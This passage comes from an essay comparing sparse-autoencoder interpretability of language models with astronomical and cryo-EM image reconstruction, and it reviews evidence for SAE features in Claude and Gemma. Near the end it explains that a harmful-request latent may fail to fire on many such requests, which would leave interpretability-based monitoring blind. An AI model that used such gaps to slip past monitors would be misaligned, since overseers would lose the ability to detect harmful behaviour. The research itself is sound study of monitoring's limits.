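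The first principle that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* is that researchers should begin by asking how much of an interpretation depends on how they measured. They also want researchers to treat the unit of explanation, whether a neuron, an SAE feature or a larger circuit, as a hypothesis, because promising results at one level don't show that the network is organised at that level. They write that SAE features, in particular, are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Measurements in every science depend on how people make them, but this is a more serious problem for SAEs because researchers know less about how a change of settings alters the result. They therefore cannot correct for it in the way a microscopist discounts a familiar fringe around an object.

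Hu and colleagues are also cautious about intervention, which Hacking relied on heavily. When neuroscientists briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers and then recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits further along, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does. Similarly, when researchers disable one component of a language model, later components can partly compensate. An intervention can therefore prove that a component makes a difference without showing what it does. The microscopist's needle avoids this problem because it only has to confirm where a structure is.

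*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use both for something inside a model and for something in the input. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries the information, from its content, the thing represented. In these terms, a latent's direction is a candidate vehicle and its label is a claim about content, so a researcher can be right about either one and wrong about the other.

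In the same paper, Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the animal's real parts, and Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If they are right, it is too much to expect an SAE to reveal *the* features of a model. But descriptions at different levels can all be true together, unlike two competing dictionaries for a single layer. If a later layer responds to f₁ and ignores f₂, a researcher with a latent for f₁ can predict the effect of changing f₁ alone more easily than a researcher with latents only for the pairs, so the two dictionaries are not equally good for prediction and intervention.

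## Pictures computed from incomplete data in astronomy and biology

Some instruments record so little data that many pictures would fit the measurements, and a computer has to pick one. An SAE has more in common with these instruments than with a lens, which forms an image without anyone having to choose among candidates. The SAE receives exact activations, but many combinations of latents would fit them equally well. Mathematicians call working back from measurements to their source an inverse problem, and they call it ill-posed if the measurements don't determine a single answer. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a preference for answers of a certain kind. The SAE's sparsity penalty is one such preference.

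Astronomers and structural biologists have worked on ill-posed problems for decades. They have produced a picture of a black hole that held up under a serious challenge, and they have also shown that a procedure can turn pure noise into a portrait of Albert Einstein.

### Imaging a black hole with seven telescopes

In 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a network of radio telescopes, produced the first image of a black hole's shadow, a dark patch inside a bright ring. The black hole, M87\*, lies at the centre of the galaxy M87, about 55 million light years away. The ring is roughly 40 microarcseconds across, and there are 3.6 billion microarcseconds in a degree. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, by the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2024), compares the EHT's resolution to that needed to see an orange on the Moon.

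At the EHT's wavelength of 1.3 mm, a single telescope that sharp would have to be about as wide as the Earth. The collaboration combined existing telescopes instead. Seven of them, at five sites in Chile, Mexico, Arizona, Hawaii and Spain, observed M87 on four nights in April 2017. Each pair of telescopes measures one component of the image, the strength and position of a pattern of stripes with a particular spacing and direction. Astronomers call this measurement a visibility:

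V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of the sky at a point, and (u, v) is the separation of the two telescopes as seen from the source, measured in wavelengths. If astronomers had a measurement at every (u, v), a standard calculation, the inverse Fourier transform, would give them the image. But seven telescopes form only 21 pairs, and many are near duplicates because some telescopes share a site. The Earth's rotation helps by slowly changing each pair's separation as seen from M87, but most of the (u, v) plane remains unmeasured. Adding stripes with spacings and directions that fall in these gaps hardly changes how well the image fits the data.

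The atmosphere and the equipment also distort each telescope's signal by an unknown factor that varies over minutes. Astronomers often estimate these factors by self-calibration. They take a trial image, find the factors that make the data agree best with it, and make a new image from the adjusted data. They can instead use closure quantities, which are combinations of measurements in which the factors cancel. For instance, when they add the phases of the visibilities around a triangle of telescopes, each telescope's phase error is added once and subtracted once.

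The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019), in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, describes two ways of arriving at a single image. An older method, CLEAN, builds the image out of points of light. A newer one, regularised maximum likelihood, looks for the image I that minimises

J(I) = Σ α_D χ²_D(I) − Σ β_R S_R(I)

Each χ² term measures how badly the image fits one type of data. Each S term scores the image for a property the astronomers prefer, and the weights α and β set the balance. The SAE's loss has the same form, apart from the minus sign. Some of the EHT's regularisers favour smooth images, and others favour images with few bright pixels, with even patches, or with a resemblance to a starting guess, but none favours a ring.

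The astronomers also require brightness to be positive everywhere and limit the image to a small field of view. Limiting the field leaves fewer independent elements for the data to determine, because an image can hold at most about (field of view ÷ finest detail)² of them, however many pixels it has. With a field of 128 microarcseconds, which two of the EHT's pipelines used, and a finest detail of about 25 microarcseconds, the limit is about 26 elements. A field of 450 microarcseconds would allow 324, with no more data to determine them. The collaboration warned that a wrongly restricted field can create false structure.

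### Blind teams and invented sources

The astronomers expected a ring because of general relativity, so they took precautions against finding one only because they wanted to. They split into four teams, which worked on the data for seven weeks without discussing it with each other. Two teams relied mainly on CLEAN and two on regularised maximum likelihood. All four produced a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south, but its thickness and the distribution of light around it varied considerably between teams.

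The teams shared the same data, so their agreement could not rule out an artefact of the array. In a second stage, the astronomers therefore invented four sources: a ring, a crescent, a filled disc and a pair of blobs. They chose shapes whose visibilities would resemble those of M87, and simulated what the EHT would have recorded from each, including noise and telescope errors. Three software pipelines processed the real and simulated data under about 49,000 combinations of settings. A combination passed if its images of M87 fitted the real data and its images of the invented sources came close enough to the originals. About 2,100 passed, and the astronomers used the best one for each pipeline to make their images of M87.

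This procedure could have tuned the pipelines to reproduce the four shapes. To check, the astronomers chose the settings again with one shape left out and then tried to reconstruct that shape. When they left out the disc, all three pipelines still produced a disc, without a hole in the middle. The pipelines could therefore produce an image without a ring when the source had none, as the last section's blank control test requires.

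Each invented source included a faint jet like the one that telescopes at longer wavelengths show coming out of M87. None of the accepted reconstructions recovered it, so the absence of a jet from the published EHT image is not evidence that M87 lacks one. The collaboration also could not determine whether three bright knots in the lower half of the ring were real.

Doboszewski and Elder analyse the case for the image as an argument from robustness. Astronomers can't alter the black hole, and they have no second EHT to repeat the observation. They can also go only so far in proving any one method reliable on a kind of object that nobody has imaged before. But they can vary the method and show that the conclusion doesn't depend on it. This protects against a fault in one analysis pipeline, but not against a fault in the data that all the pipelines share. Hacking's dense bodies had stronger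 support, because two separate instruments recorded them.

### The dispute over the ring

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, argued that there was such a fault. They reanalysed the public data with a standard technique that alternates between self-calibration and imaging, and they allowed a much wider field of view. Their image has a bright core with a knot about 33 microarcseconds away, a less certain third feature to the west, and a jet.

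They argued that the ring was an artefact. The 2017 array lacked pairs of telescopes sensitive to stripes about 40 microarcseconds apart. Because of its gaps, the array's response to a single point of light has secondary peaks, and the distance from the main peak to the first of these matches the ring's diameter. They said that restricting the image to a narrow field of view then helps turn these peaks into a ring. When they removed this restriction from one of the EHT's pipelines, the ring disappeared and a core and knot appeared. They also obtained rings of about the right size from simulated data for a single point.

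Their comparison of the two images shows that the data do little to establish which is correct. For the last two nights, the typical mismatch with the measured closure phases was 43.2 degrees for their image and 43.7 degrees for the ring. They conceded that if this fit proves the ring correct, it also proves their own image correct. Their image fitted the strengths of the visibilities better, but they had self-calibrated the data to each image before making the comparison. They noted that such a comparison can only show that an image is consistent with its own calibration.

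The collaboration replied in a short statement, *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*, that the critics had misunderstood its data and methods. It said that rings appear under a broad range of assumptions, including different fields of view, that the data can't constrain a large jet, and that four independent analyses had found a ring. It did not discuss the simulated point. That simulation is less damaging than it sounds, because a point of light gives equally strong visibilities for every pair of telescopes, whereas M87's fall almost to zero at two separations. The invented disc and pair of blobs have similar dips, so they are better stand-ins for an M87 without a ring. The charge about the field of view was harder to dismiss. The critics restated their case in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), adding a comparison with lower-frequency images.

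New observations address the dispute more directly than further arguments about the old ones. The array gained a telescope in Greenland in 2018 and two more, in Arizona and France, in 2021, which changed the gaps in its coverage. If the gaps had produced the ring, its size should have changed when they did. Akiyama, Albentosa-Ruíz and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon-scale variability of M87\* from 2017–2021 EHT observations*, found a diameter of 43.9 ± 0.6 microarcseconds in 2017, 2018 and 2021. The distribution of light around the ring did vary, as astronomers expect of turbulent gas.

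Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87*, addressed the objection about the field of view. Their method uses only closure quantities, so no self-calibration step can pull the data towards a trial image. It fills the gaps with a neural network trained on pictures unrelated to astronomy. The training still biases the result towards certain images, but nobody tuned that bias to black holes. On the best data from each year, the ring appeared with fields of 128, 225 and 450 microarcseconds, and its average diameter over all nights was 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds. On poorer data the ring was sometimes less clear. Lai and colleagues suggest that poorer data explains why the critics, who had demonstrated the problem on the data from 5 April 2017, found the picture so sensitive to the field of view.

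In the same study, Lai and colleagues found that the ring's width and the darkness of its centre vary with the imaging method, and concluded that these features probably do not reflect the source. One of the EHT's own pipelines starts from a blob 40 microarcseconds wide, and it produces repeated ghost images if the blob is two or three times as wide. The ring's existence and diameter are now well supported, but its thickness in the picture depends largely on the choice of software.

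### Einstein from noise

Biologists use cryo-electron microscopy to find the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They freeze many copies of a molecule and photograph them with a beam of electrons. A strong beam would destroy the molecules, so they use a weak one, which makes each picture mostly noise. The copies also lie at unknown positions and angles, so biologists shift and turn each picture to match a reference as closely as possible, then average the pictures. If the pictures contain the molecule, averaging should cancel out the noise and make the molecule clearer.

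In 2009, Shatsky and colleagues aligned 1,000 images of pure noise to a photograph of Einstein, and the average was a recognisable Einstein, which *BMC Biology* reprinted in *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*. Henderson (2013) warned in *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy* that this effect can mislead experimenters acting in good faith, especially when they study smaller structures. The effect has figured in disputes, most notably over the structure of an HIV molecule, according to *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025).

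A picture with two pixels is enough to show how it happens. Let each noise image be a pair of independent random numbers (a, b), both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The plain average of many such images tends to (0, 0). Now take as the reference an image with a bright left pixel, (1, 0), and suppose that the only way to align an image is to swap its pixels or leave them alone. The better match always has the larger number on the left, so the average of the aligned images tends to

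(E[max(a, b)], E[min(a, b)]) = (1/√π, −1/√π) ≈ (0.56, −0.56)

The average now has a bright left pixel and a dark right one, although none of the images contained anything. More images don't help, because they only bring the average closer to 0.56 and −0.56.

The same reasoning applies to a full photograph. The match between a noise image and the reference is zero on average for any fixed shift, but the best match out of many possible shifts is above zero on average. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) explains that the noise no longer averages out because the shift applied to each image depends on the noise in that image. *Einstein from Noise* (2024) shows that the average remains positively correlated with the reference under arbitrary types of noise. The phases of the average's Fourier components, which largely determine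 where edges fall, also converge to those of the reference. Their mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n images, so the portrait becomes more recognisable as more noise images are averaged.

Self-calibration in radio astronomy carries a related risk, since it also adjusts data to fit a trial picture. SAE training has a similar loop, although it doesn't start from a photograph. A latent becomes active on activations that match its encoder, and training then moves its direction to fit those same activations. An SAE trained on pure noise would therefore also produce a dictionary of directions, so SAE results need to be compared with those from a network that has learned nothing.

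Biologists have developed safeguards, including a way to measure how much false detail a reconstruction contains. In *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013) replace the finest detail in the recorded images with noise and repeat the reconstruction. Any fine detail in the new result must come from the procedure, so they know how much to discount in the original. Biologists also divide their images into two halves, build a structure from each and compare them. This works only if the halves do not share a detailed reference, because two sets of noise aligned to the same photograph of Einstein will both produce averages that resemble it. For very noisy data, *Einstein from Noise* advises biologists never to rely on the aligned average alone.

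### Brain maps and photographs

Neuroscientists and philosophers have had a similar argument about brain images in which coloured patches seem to show regions "lighting up". Roskies (2007), in *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?*, argued that the public treats these images like photographs and shouldn't. Functional MRI detects magnetic changes caused by changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by three to five seconds, and the signal rises whether neurons are exciting or inhibiting each other. The image usually shows the difference in signal between two tasks, so the same scan can give a very different image if the researcher chooses a different comparison task. Unlike a photograph, the image can't be understood without further explanation, because a viewer can't tell from it which tasks or statistical tests were used, or whether it shows one brain or an average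 of many. Roskies still considers the scans good evidence of where activity changes. Klein (2010), in *Images are not the evidence in neuroimaging*, argued that the images are poor evidence for what a region does. They show the results of significance tests, and in a system as densely connected as the brain, a statistically significant difference between two tasks doesn't establish a region's function. Klein sees the images as a guide to where to analyse the data further.

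A page of labelled latents has some of the same defects. Readers can't tell from it how large the dictionary was, which sparsity rule produced it or how many other dictionaries would have fitted. An SAE has a clear advantage over a scanner because it receives the network's own activations rather than a delayed side effect of brain activity. But this removes only the uncertainty about the signal, and Klein's objection is about function. On that view, a latent is a good place to begin an experiment on the network.

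### Why astronomers can trust the ring

Doboszewski and Elder (2026) report in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers sometimes regard imaging algorithms as part of the telescope. This is reasonable for the EHT because its users have tested how the picture depends on the source. They know from the invented disc that a source without a ring would have given a different picture. They also know which parts of the picture stay the same when the method changes, so they can report the diameter and withhold judgement on the knots. They did not need to find the one correct image or follow every step of the calculation to do this. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may even trust machine-learning methods that nobody fully understands, provided other methods offer independent checks. By this standard, an SAE could support observation without yielding a unique dictionary, if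 its users could say which latents depend on the network and which on the settings.

Astronomers could also test the picture against a theory of the source that did not come from the EHT's data. According to general relativity, the shadow of a non-rotating black hole with mass M at distance D has an angular diameter of 6√3 GM/(c²D), where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Astronomers had earlier estimated the mass of M87's black hole at 6.6 billion solar masses from the motion of stars and 3.5 billion from the motion of gas. These masses imply diameters of about 40 and 21 microarcseconds. The EHT's ring agrees with the first and conflicts with the second, but it could have conflicted with both.

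People disagree about whether SAE users have a comparable theory. SAE users can appeal to the linear representation hypothesis and to superposition, but these don't predict how many meaningful directions a given layer has or where those directions point, so almost any dictionary is compatible with them. The model's behaviour does support some expectations, since a model that can discuss the Golden Gate Bridge must hold information about it somewhere. But that information could be spread over many directions, or take a form that no single latent captures.

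## The features Anthropic found in Claude and the evidence for them

Without a theory that predicts a network's directions, SAE users have to test latents one at a time, checking which texts activate a latent and what the network does when they change its value. Anthropic has carried out the best-known tests, first on a tiny language model and then on its commercial models. Its results are the strongest evidence that SAEs show something real inside a network. But Anthropic's researchers chose which latents to test and which examples to print, so the published results may not be representative.

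### Arabic script in a one-layer model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer and did most of their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They looked most closely at a few latents for text that a simple program can recognise, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, and said they had cherry-picked these because they were easy to analyse.

Bricken and colleagues first tested the Arabic latent for specificity, meaning how often the text is in Arabic script when the latent is active. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, a share more than 600 times as large. The share was 98% where the latent's value was above 5 and only 25% where it was barely active. The weak activity may not matter much, since small values have little effect on the output. But they also point out that a latent whose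 direction is slightly off from the ideal one would behave inconsistently at low values.

Conversely, sensitivity is how often the latent is active when the text is in Arabic script. The latent did not respond to the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the". Where the model's vocabulary splits an Arabic character into two tokens, it responded only to the second. Other latents responded to these cases. The latent's activity correlated strongly (0.74) with a program's estimate of whether the text was in Arabic script, but "one of several latents for Arabic script" would have been a more accurate label.

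As an independent check, the researchers changed the latent's value and examined the model's output. When they set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. When they held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced text that fitted the label. These results make it unlikely that the latent only records a textual pattern the model doesn't use. They are also easier to interpret than similar results from larger models, because a latent in a one-layer model affects the output almost directly.

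To test ordinary latents, co-author Adam Jermyn rated examples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activation, because many neurons that respond to unrelated things look consistent when only their strongest examples are shown. Jermyn rated 412 ranges of activation in all. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A rating above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis. In a separate test, Claude used the labels to judge which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The latents were clearly easier to describe than the neurons, but 74% accuracy also means that many labels were a poor guide to a latent's effect on the output.

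### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. This addressed a possible objection that a one-layer model is too simple to tell us much about a commercial one. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million that were active at least once.

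The "Golden Gate Bridge" latent comes from this largest dictionary. Almost all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones are on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The latent responds to more than the English words "Golden Gate". It is also active on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Russian, Greek and several other languages, and on photographs of the bridge, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text.

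The researchers then clamped the latent, meaning they held it at ten times its highest recorded value on every token, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had labeled the latent by looking at texts that activate it, and the label also matched the latent's effect in a conversation where it would normally be inactive.

Another latent passed more varied tests. It was active on misspelled variable names in three programming languages, division by zero and other bugs, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers clamped it to a high value, Claude reported an error in code that had none. When they clamped it to a negative value, Claude predicted what faulty code would have printed without the bug. This is better evidence than the bridge experiment because clamping had an effect in both directions and changed what Claude concluded about the code,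 rather than only changing the subject.

In the most informative experiment, which used no extreme values, Claude had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far Claude's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five latents that mattered most had labels for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about the team's biggest rival instead, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles hardly mattered, as one would expect from their labels. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the original prompt, so a researcher who looked only at the most active latents would have missed it. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on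 some other prompts they found no such intermediate steps.

Even in this study, several latents are active together when the model processes the bridge's name. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents have labels for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in various languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. The dictionary is also incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. The absence of a latent is therefore no more evidence that the model lacks a concept than the absence of a jet from the EHT image is evidence that M87 has no jet.

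### Graphs of a replacement model

A latent describes at most what a model represents at one point in its computation. To follow the computation from one step to the next, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, which is easier to interpret. The transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the neurons' output from their input instead of rebuilding a single activation. Each of its latents reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones. The result is called a "replacement model". An attribution graph then shows, for one prompt, how the tokens and the active latents influence each other and the next token.

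In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through latents for saying that word's first letter in the right position, and ends at "DAG".

The graph, however, describes the replacement model, which reproduces the original imperfectly. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded those the original got wrong or predicted with very high confidence. For the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had a reconstruction error of 21.7% with an average of 235 latents active per token. To study a single prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" that supply what the replacement misses. They also fix the model's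 attention, which moves information between tokens, at the values it had in the original. These corrections guarantee that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

The graph shows error nodes influencing other nodes but does not explain where the error nodes come from. When someone asked Claude for malware in jumbled capital and lowercase letters, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Holding attention fixed leaves a different gap in the explanation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a "B" latent was active on the correct option, but not how the model identified the correct option.

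Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing latents in the original model. One latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent in the original model. Predictions of a change's effects were fairly accurate one layer later but much worse after many layers. The simplest graph may not be the most faithful to the original model. On a prompt about capital cities, a version of the graph with a separate transcoder for each layer showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several steps, while the cross-layer version reduced the repeated Copenhagen steps to one. If the original model does have this loop, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

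In the same study, the researchers were able to check labels against every relevant input, which is rarely possible. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and recorded which latents were active on each. Several labels they had written after reading ordinary example texts turned out to be wrong. One latent that had seemed to stand for sums ending in 5 responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse such mistakes must be for the dozens of latents related to refusing a request, since nobody can list all the relevant inputs for those.

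### What successful steering can establish

All these studies rely on intervention, as Hacking's microscopist did with the glass needle, but steering is a less exact test than moving a needle. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to set a latent outside the range of values it takes on real text before steering had an interesting effect. When they set a latent to a hundred times its maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one word repeated indefinitely.

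The two-neuron example from the first section shows why large changes are hard to interpret. Suppose a later layer reads the feature f₁ by taking the inner product of the activation with f₁. Adding c times a direction d of length one to the activation then changes that reading by

c (d · f₁)

If d is f₁, the change is c. If d is the pair f₁ + f₂ = (0.5, 0.866), the change is 0.5c, and the reading of f₂ also rises by 0.5c. A researcher who looks only for the predicted effect will not notice the rise in f₂. The pair isn't a unit that the network uses, but adding twice as much of it steers the network just as well as f₁ does. Even a direction with a cosine of 0.1 to f₁ would work at ten times the strength.

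If steering along a direction reliably makes Claude talk about one particular bridge, that direction is very likely related to how Claude represents the bridge. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 to any given direction, so steering along the random one at ten times the strength would have only about a sixth of the effect. But the experiment can't distinguish the direction the model uses from a neighbouring one, or from a mixture that contains it.

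Templeton and colleagues ran a small test of whether the dictionary adds anything to other ways of finding directions. They took seven cases in which a latent had steered Claude successfully. For each, they built an alternative direction by subtracting the activations on one or two unrelated texts from those on one or two relevant texts. The alternative worked about as well as the latent in two cases and failed in five. But they had chosen the seven cases because the latent worked, which favours the latents, and they noted that alternatives built from more examples might do as well or better.

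*AxBench* (2025) made the comparison on a large scale, with 500 concepts and Gemma 2, an open model from Google. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The steered model had to answer an ordinary question, such as where to visit today, and bring in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant to the question and about the concept. Asking the model to include the concept worked better than steering it with an SAE, and so did finetuning (further training on suitable examples). SAEs also did worse than four simpler methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept. After this and another negative study, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

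The steering result matters more to engineers than to anyone asking whether SAEs observe a network. Language models are trained to follow instructions, so it is unsurprising that prompting works well, and this doesn't show that a latent misdescribes the activations. The detection result is more relevant because if a latent were the model's own variable for a concept, we would expect it to detect that concept very well.

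*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to *AxBench*, found that much of the problem lay in the labels. When the researchers chose labels by a different method from the one used for Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute and that *AxBench* had used as a baseline. A poor steering score for "the latent for X" can therefore mean that someone attached X to the wrong latent, which is a fault in the labelling and not in the dictionary.

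Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reported a preliminary finding of a similar problem in its own models. When a model is asked for the colour of grass, it activates two latents that both appear to stand for "green", since they respond to similar texts and make similar words more likely. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second has no effect. The researchers then looked at which later latents each one influences, and found that the second was connected to latents for hex codes, which programmers use to specify colours. When they asked for the hex code of green and suppressed the second latent, the model gave the code for blue.

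They then collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike, in each of which only one latent changed the answer to a certain prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 meant always ranking the right latent first, 1 meant always ranking it last, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing, when given only the texts that most activate each latent, which are the usual basis for a label. Adding the words that each latent promotes and its connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355. The groups were small and deliberately difficult, so labels are probably a better guide in general than they were in this test.

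Removing a latent is a gentler intervention than clamping it, and it can be compared with a control. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) identified nine latents that were active whenever Gemma 2 performed a task with made-up rules linking certain words to a label. Removing them cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other, similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average, so the original nine clearly contributed to the task. However, the size of such effects varied with the kind of SAE. In another SAE for the same layer, removing 25 latents selected in the same way reduced accuracy only to 76.5%.

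Hoang and colleagues also removed single latents in many contexts and compared how the output changed. The changes rarely pointed in a common direction. A latent can thus have a clear label and a real effect that varies by context, so one successful steering experiment is weak evidence about what the latent does in other contexts. Hoang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which SAEs with random, untrained directions did about as well at causal editing as trained ones, which is another reason to use controls.

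### How the choice of examples affects the result

*Scaling Monosemanticity* shows a few passages for each latent, taken from the 20 that activate it most. It also links to random samples and checks specificity at lower levels of activity. Many other presentations of SAE results show only the top examples, a practice Bricken and colleagues had avoided in their blind ratings.

Researchers also choose which latents to present. Templeton and colleagues had millions to search through, so they often wrote prompts about a subject and kept the latents that were active on all of them, leaving out any that were also active on contrasting prompts. In a related method, common in studies of how models reason, researchers run two collections of text through the model and keep the latents whose activity differs most between them. This method always returns some latents, because some latents in any dictionary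 must differ more than others.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents chosen in this way. They compared step-by-step solutions to problems with general web text and selected the 100 latents that best separated the two. But the solutions differ from web text in vocabulary as well as in reasoning. A latent that responds only to phrases common in the solutions, such as "Let's break down" and "We are given", would also separate them from web text. The researchers therefore inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into the web text, which still contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this made between 45% and 90% of the selected latents significantly more active.

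That range includes small effects. In the 14 combinations of the main experiments, the words had a large effect on 23 to 66 of each 100 latents, which is still far too many to trust the contrast by itself.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the latents that had not responded to the inserted words. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each latent detected and then try to show that the latent wasn't detecting reasoning. Gemini wrote texts that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased solutions so that they kept the same reasoning but no longer activated it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine "reasoning feature".

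This standard is strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also gave the final verdict. Perhaps few latents of any kind would pass it, and the Arabic-script latent, which misses "al-", could also fail. The result would be more convincing if a latent of known function had passed the same test. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that perhaps no single latent captures a model's reasoning. The experiment does show that a large difference in activity between two collections of text is not enough to justify the label "reasoning".

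Ma and colleagues also explain why sparsity might favour catchphrases over reasoning. They model an activation as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a remainder that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. Suppose the cue has strength 1, and the remainder is equally large overall but spread over 100 directions at right angles to the cue and to each other, with random, normally distributed strengths of typical size 0.1. Suppose also that the dictionary contains exactly the right 101 directions. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best value for each latent is its true strength moved λ/2 closer to zero, or zero if the true strength is smaller than λ/2 in size. If λ is 0.6, the cue keeps a value of 0.7. Each part of the remainder must exceed three times its typical size to be recorded, and on about three-quarters of inputs, no part does. Only the cue's latent is then active,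 although the cue accounts for just half of the activation's squared length. Real SAEs are more complicated, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, but the example shows how a perfect dictionary could still give a one-sided description.

### Texts that should activate a latent and don't

The texts that activate a latent can show whether it responds to unrelated material, but not whether it misses relevant text. Bricken and colleagues could measure how much Arabic text their Arabic latent missed because a program can recognise Arabic script. Templeton and colleagues had no such program for most of Claude's latents and said they found it hard to measure how reliably a latent responds to relevant text (its sensitivity).

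Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem with a test that uses no labels. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a latent and asked it to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2, most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on no more than a fifth.

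Some of the new texts might have failed to activate a latent because they weren't similar enough to its real examples. To check this, human raters compared texts that had failed with texts that had activated the latent, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it, so most of the failures were due to the latents rather than to dissimilar texts.

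The 82 cases are about 6% of the latents with high scores, but the true share with poor sensitivity could be higher. Tian and colleagues could test only latents that are active fairly often and that still respond when the surrounding text is cut to a short passage. These two conditions ruled out 79% of the latents in this dictionary, probably including many of the more complicated ones. Tian and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity on average.

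Poor sensitivity is the more dangerous fault when monitoring a model. A latent for harmful requests may activate only on harmful requests and still fail to activate on half of them. Someone who sees it activate correctly could easily take its inactivity as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Proposing concepts and confirming them

Peng and colleagues suggest that the bad results for SAEs come from tasks that start with a known concept, such as detecting basketball players or making a model mention a bridge, and the good results come from tasks where nobody knows the relevant concepts beforehand. In one set of 113 detection tasks, SAE latents gave no advantage over the original activations. This makes sense to Peng and colleagues because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from. Prompting can steer a model towards a concept that someone has already thought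 of, but an SAE can supply candidates that nobody had considered.

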